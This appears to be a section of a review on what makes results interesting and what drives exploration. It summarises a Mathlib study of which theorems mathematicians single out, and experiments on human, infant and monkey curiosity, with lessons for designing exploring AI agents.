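Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied the choices that mathematicians had already made. The main source was Mathlib, a library of about 237,000 hand-written theorems checked by Lean. Mathematicians single out some of these by describing them as main results in a file's documentation, by including them in lists such as "100 theorems", or by giving them names. Gangloff calculated 15 features of each theorem and its proof and fitted a weighted sum:

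interest = Σ weight × feature

where each feature is a percentile within the theorem's branch of mathematics. The features include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the longest chain of earlier results on which the theorem depends. All of them are available as soon as someone proves the theorem.

Each score below is the probability that a theorem someone singled out ranks above a theorem from the same branch that nobody singled out. Random ranking would score 0.5.

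| Ranked by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the statement | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Novelty compared with earlier results | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
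| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The full set of features outperformed each feature alone, which is good evidence against relying on one measure. The proof-to-statement ratio, which some recent systems use alone, gives high scores to routine calculations with long proofs and a low score to Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes. Adding later use to the 15 features did not improve the ranking of theorems, so an agent would not have to wait for others to use its theorem. For definitions, however, later use was a better predictor than the features of which ones mathematicians single out (0.677 versus 0.609).

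A score of 0.783 is less impressive for an agent that wants a short reading list, because only 1.4% of the theorems are main results and the top of the ranking can still consist largely of other theorems. The features also don't reliably distinguish between versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements. Initial results were better because the text earlier in the file had been written to lead up to the original. Without that clue, the features ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance, and ranked special cases above the original 84% of the time when the training data included no special cases.

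### Shared and personal taste

People who document files, compile lists and name theorems could have quite different ideas of what is interesting. Gangloff fitted one set of weights for all three groups and measured how much of each group's own predictive power it kept:

share = (score with common weights − 0.5) / (score with own weights − 0.5)

This is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for main results, 99% for the lists and 98% for named theorems. The common weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, depend on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several branches of mathematics.

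Taste did not detectably differ between branches of mathematics. Weights fitted separately to algebra, probability and other branches predicted slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them together. Individual mathematicians did differ in taste, but the differences were small compared with what they share. For 500 prolific authors, Gangloff looked at which theorems they chose to state in the introductions of their papers, and estimated each author's departure from the common weights twice, using separate halves of their work. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with at most 0.05 for random sets of papers in the same field.

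### The weight of surprisal and novelty

In about 70% of pairs, a language model gave the statement of a listed theorem a lower average surprisal per symbol than that of an unlisted one. Surprisal made almost no difference for main results. The listed theorems may have scored lower because the model had seen them many times in training, although Gangloff hid their names. This measure also concerns the wording of a statement, whereas AutoDiscovery measures belief in its truth. A theorem can be surprising and still use familiar words, so the result does not show that mathematicians dislike surprises.

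Novelty has a small positive weight when it is measured as difference from earlier theorems in the library. Its score of 0.554 for main results is only slightly better than chance, and it has almost no effect for the other two groups. The weight is negative when novelty is measured as difference from the results used in the proof, so mathematicians tend to single out theorems that resemble the results their proofs use. (Gangloff's main text gives the opposite direction, but the detailed figures support this one.) An agent that collected the most novel or surprising theorems would therefore be poor at finding the ones mathematicians value.

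### Human choices and custom

Agreement among mathematicians may reflect their shared training more than the theorems themselves. Gangloff calls such agreement "intersubjectivity" and accepts that it cannot show that a theorem is interesting in itself. A theorem is more likely to be cited if its author is well known, a result is usually named after the first person to prove it, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach.

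Gangloff tested how far the agreement extends by applying Mathlib's weights to two libraries that other communities built on different logical foundations. Using the five features that all three libraries share, the weights scored 0.769 on the "100 theorems" list in Metamath's main library, close to the 0.778 for weights fitted to that library. For theorems named after people in the HOL Light library, Mathlib's weights scored 0.749, compared with 0.715 for the library's own weights. They failed on Metamath's other named results, scoring 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law.

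The successes are weaker evidence than they appear. The "100 theorems" list is the same in every library, and the theorems named after famous people are mostly the same too. The communities wrote their proofs separately but inherited these choices from the same mathematical culture. Stronger evidence comes from weights learned from papers of 2010 to 2018, which also predicted which theorems authors put in the introductions of papers from 2025 and 2026. The score was 0.587, though, which is not far above chance.

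Custom matters less for a program meant to produce theorems that today's mathematicians will want to read than for one meant to find theorems they have overlooked. The first program has to predict mathematicians' habits as part of its task. But a theorem buried as a lemma in a little-read paper counts as uninteresting in these data, even if mathematicians would have valued it had they noticed it, so a program trained on their choices would learn to pass over similar theorems.

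## What people and animals explore

To study what draws a learner's attention when training has little influence, psychologists use simple displays and games, and compare the results with what each measure predicts. Infants and monkeys have not been taught what to find interesting, the way mathematicians learn from one another which theorems to admire, and even adults get little guidance in a game they have never played.

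### Where people look

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi tested whether information gain predicts where people look. Eight people watched clips of street scenes, video games and television while a camera tracked their eyes. The 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total, and four people watched each one. For each of 10,192 jumps of gaze, the researchers calculated six measures at the spot where the gaze was about to land and at randomly chosen spots. A measure that predicts gaze better should differ more between the two kinds of spot.

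Of the six measures, brightness variation, edge density and entropy described the still image, while motion, saliency (how much a spot stands out as an outlier) and information gain responded to change. Information gain scored nearly 20% better at predicting gaze than saliency, the runner-up, and 60% better than entropy. About 72% of gaze jumps landed on spots with above-average information gain, rising to 84% for jumps on which all four viewers agreed. The information gain from random pixels soon drops, as in Baldi's example of television snow.

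The program calculated information gain only from colour, orientation, movement and similar features of small patches of the image. It did not account for what a viewer was doing, such as following a ball or waiting for someone to speak, which may be why the results depend on the footage. In a follow-up by Berg, Boehnke and colleagues (2006), 59% of human gaze jumps and 56% of monkeys' landed on spots with above-average surprise, but agreement with the model ranged from 35% to 77% across types of clip.

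### Neither too predictable nor too surprising

Shifts of gaze don't show what holds attention once something has caught it. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) studied this in *The Goldilocks Effect* by measuring when infants stopped watching. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven or eight months watched cartoon boxes open and close, one box at a time. Each box had its own toy, which appeared with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. A display ended when the infant looked away for one second, or after a minute.

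The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner with a uniform prior, like the agent watching the unknown-bias coin. After a toy has appeared ten times in a row, seeing it again has a surprisal of 0.13 bits, while seeing an empty box has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, when the event had a 42% chance of happening, and more likely to look away when events were more predictable or more surprising than that.

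The effect was small. An event one standard deviation from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by about 5%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes at once, gave a clearer result. When the ideal learner predicted each toy from the one before it, the same difference in surprisal raised the chance of looking away by 43%.

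Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed 80 similar sequences to five male rhesus macaques. The monkeys received a drop of water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, so watching earned them nothing extra. Like infants, they looked away most from very predictable and very surprising events, and they turned fastest towards events in between. The evidence for the looking-away pattern weakened once the researchers controlled for factors such as repeated objects (p = 0.04). It disappeared when they calculated surprisal from the preceding event, the method that had worked best for infants.

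These results count against the idea that infants simply seek surprisal, since infants who did would have watched the rarest events longest. The results also fit poorly with the idea that infants seek information gain, at least as calculated for the ideal learner. After the toy has appeared ten times, an empty box changes that learner's beliefs by 0.55 bits, about 100 times as much as another appearance does. Infants tended to look away from events like the empty box, which would have taught the ideal learner most.

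Several other explanations predict a preference for moderate surprise, including learning progress and compression progress. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants may avoid events that take too many bits to remember. Infants might also simply enjoy moderate surprise. A long run of fair coin flips would help separate these explanations, because each flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, close to the infants' favourite level. An infant who enjoys moderate surprise should keep watching, while one who seeks progress should eventually get bored. But a one-minute display has room for only 30 events, so this difference would have little time to appear.

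### Choosing what to practise

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports data from 382 adults who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, the player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third the food depended on both. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

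Every player practised each family 15 times and then chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to play whatever they liked. The players expecting a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family. The others spent 23% of their turns on it and chose the easiest family most often, on 33% of turns.

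People preparing for a test understandably spent a long time on the random family, because they were doing worst on it and a difficult rule that a player hasn't yet spotted can look just like randomness. Telling players to expect a test slightly improved their final scores overall, but it also led some of them to keep practising something they could not learn.

To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a score:

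appeal = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

The researchers calculated learning progress and accuracy from a player's last 15 guesses about each family, and fitted the weights on the two measures separately for each player. For 71% of the players expecting a test and 74% of the others, using both measures described their choices better than using either alone or assuming random choice. People who mainly followed learning progress spent less time on the random family than those who mainly sought low accuracy, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64%, compared with 35%).

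The better fit shows that learning progress is related to people's choices, but not that most people seek it. After rescaling, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 for the free players and 0.06 for those expecting a test, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in both groups. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families on which they were improving. The comparison of mastery is also limited, because the researchers did not assign people to a strategy and players who learn quickly make more progress to follow.

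### A game of hide-and-seek

In an earlier experiment, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb found no sign that people follow learning progress. They let adults choose among 64 games and asked them how much they were improving. The answers did not predict what people chose next, but difficulty and novelty did. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people may judge their own progress badly, so they calculated progress from participants' guesses instead.

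In their game, three cartoon characters took turns hiding behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where they expected the character to reappear. One character's hiding places varied a lot around a fairly stable centre. Another hid close to a centre that often moved, and the third was in between on both counts. Players could switch characters at any time and received nothing for a correct guess.

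Among the 55 adults in the analysis, the odds of leaving a character fell by 12% for each additional standard deviation of learning progress. When people switched, they preferred characters they had played with less and those with higher expected progress. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty shrank as the game went on.

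The same team gave the game to 102 four-year-olds (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). They analysed data from 87 of the children, who played for about four minutes on average. Both novelty and expected learning progress predicted which character a child chose next, though the evidence for progress was weaker (p = 0.04). Expected prediction error had no detectable effect.

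Decisions to leave a character were less consistent. Children whose guesses improved during the game tended to leave when their progress was low, as the adults had. Children whose guesses did not improve tended to stay with familiar characters and to leave when progress was high. Poli and colleagues note that staying with a familiar character might lead to poor learning, or that poor learners might prefer what they know.

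Both studies measure current progress as the fall in error from one guess to the next. That fall is hard to separate from luck, so an adult who stays after any lucky guess would appear to be following learning progress. The study of children partly addresses this by including prediction error as a separate explanation.

### Finding a way through unfamiliar images

A person looking for something in an unfamiliar place gets less feedback than a person playing a guessing game. In the 11-image network that Xu and colleagues built, most wrong buttons led to one of three trap images far from the goal. Finding the goal by clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 clicks. The 12 participants took 118 on average the first time, with no sign that they were getting closer.

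Novelty-seeking explains how they could do this. People kept falling into the traps, so those images soon became familiar, while the images near the goal remained rare. A novelty-seeking model predicted 51% of individual clicks during this first search, compared with at most 46% for surprisal-seeking models and 25% for random guessing. Surprise instead affected the speed of learning. After the researchers secretly swapped two images, the best model learned more than eight times as fast from highly surprising events as from expected ones.

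Each button in this network always led to the same image, so there was no noisy TV to distract anyone. Some of the same researchers then added one in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, where 57 people explored a network of 61 images. Eight images formed the main route and its traps, three were goals, and the other 50 formed a random region. There, one button always led back to the main route, while the other two led to a random image in the region.

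Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, which paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs per visit. The main route almost always led to the same goal, whose value the researchers had chosen at random for each person. After the first success, participants who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, while those who had found the 4-franc goal could only lose time by looking further.

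People who had found the 2-franc goal searched the most, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. People with the 4-franc goal explored less, but some still spent time in the random region. Being lost does not fully explain this exploration. When the researchers later asked participants to draw the connections between images, each link on the route from the traps to the last image before the goal was drawn correctly by at least 75% of them, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

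The researchers fitted models that differed only in their intrinsic reward. The novelty-seeking model described most participants best, and the information-gain model came second. In the random region, information gain fades, as it does with other noise, but each jump among the region's 50 images still has a surprisal of about 5.6 bits.

Novelty also remains high in this model because it depends on how rare an image is compared with the others. Suppose someone spends half their clicks in the random region. Each image there makes up about 1% of what they have seen, so its novelty stays at about 6.6 bits however long they continue. If they split the other half equally among the eight images outside it, each of those has a novelty of 4 bits. A count-based bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times an image has been seen, would instead shrink for every image as it is seen more often. The result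 is evidence that people seek relatively rare images, and may not extend to every measure of novelty.

The experiment also doesn't show that people would stare at static. Participants could press a button to get a different picture, which the researchers compare to switching channels or scrolling through videos on social media. Someone can enjoy the next picture without being curious about the rule that selected it. For the 2-franc group, searching the region was also reasonable at first, since any unseen image might have been a better goal. After 50 random jumps, a person would still not have seen about 18 of the 50 images. The 4-franc group's behaviour is better evidence that novelty attracts people, because this group already had the best goal.

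### Why the results differ

The studies of free choice gave people different options and incentives, and none of them compared all the measures:

| Study | Options | Goal or payment | Main explanations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and colleagues | Four guessing activities, one random | Flat fee; half expected a test | Accuracy, learning progress |
| Poli and colleagues, adults | Three hiding characters | No reward for correct guesses | Learning progress, novelty, random switching |
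| Poli and colleagues, children | Three hiding characters | No reward for correct guesses | Learning progress, novelty, prediction error |
| Xu and colleagues | 11 images, nothing random | Find the goal image | Novelty, surprisal, optimism about untried actions |
| *Novelty as a drive of human exploration* | 61 images, 50 in a random region | 2 to 4 francs per goal | Novelty, surprisal, information gain |

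In the guessing games, players learned after every turn how well they had done, so they could notice whether they were improving. People exploring the image networks got no score, and their only sign of success was reaching a goal. Noticing that a picture is new is much easier than judging whether one's mental map has become more accurate. People may therefore rely on learning progress when a task shows it to them and on novelty otherwise. Nobody has tested this directly by adding and removing feedback in the same task.

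People's goals also affect how they explore. Telling players about a test changed their favourite monster family from the easiest to the random one, and the value of the goal changed how long people explored the images. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave people a more definite question. Participants uncovered pictures in a two-by-two grid by looking at them, and had to decide which of three scenes the pictures formed. For example, a bird next to a cat meant "flee", and a bird next to a seed meant "feed".

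Models explained the eye movements better when they assumed that people look where they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. People also used habits, such as scanning from left to right as if reading, and those who relied less on habit identified the scenes better. Information gain seems to describe people's exploration well when they know exactly what they need to find out, but someone exploring 61 images has a much vaguer question.

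Part of the disagreement may arise because several measures can predict the same choice. An option that a person has rarely tried is novel, and it usually also offers more information and more room for improvement. In the 61-image network, models in which people seek surprisal or information gain also reproduced several of the main patterns, but the novelty-seeking model fit the details better. Even that model correctly predicted only a little over 40% of clicks in the first round, where chance was 33%, and just over 60% in the last. The researchers describe it as a summary of the data and do not claim that it shows how people actually decide.

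Novelty is also hard to test when people choose freely, because their own choices determine what is familiar. Someone who likes one monster family will play it often, which can look like a preference for familiarity in a model of their choices. Ten and colleagues left familiarity out of their main model for this reason, although accuracy and learning progress still mattered when they added it.

### What an agent can learn from people

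The experiments suggest that people combine several motives, including novelty, learning progress and the hope of a reward, and that the task determines how much each one counts. No single measure is therefore likely to describe human curiosity in general. The evidence for learning progress is strongest when people practise activities with clear feedback, and for novelty when they search for something.

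A model can describe people's behaviour accurately even if that behaviour is a poor way to learn. In the 61-image network, participants kept returning to a region that could not improve their earnings, while simulated agents that sought information gain explored it less over time. The monster game gives similar evidence, since players who mainly followed learning progress mastered more than those who mainly sought difficulty. A designer who wants an artificial agent to predict or imitate people might still make it seek novelty. To make an agent learn efficiently, however, the designer needs to compare how much agents learn with each measure, because a measure that fits human choices well may not help agents learn.

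Human behaviour may still suggest useful shortcuts. Novelty is much easier to track than information gain, and in the 11-image network it seems to have guided people well enough to search about 85 times more efficiently than random clicking.
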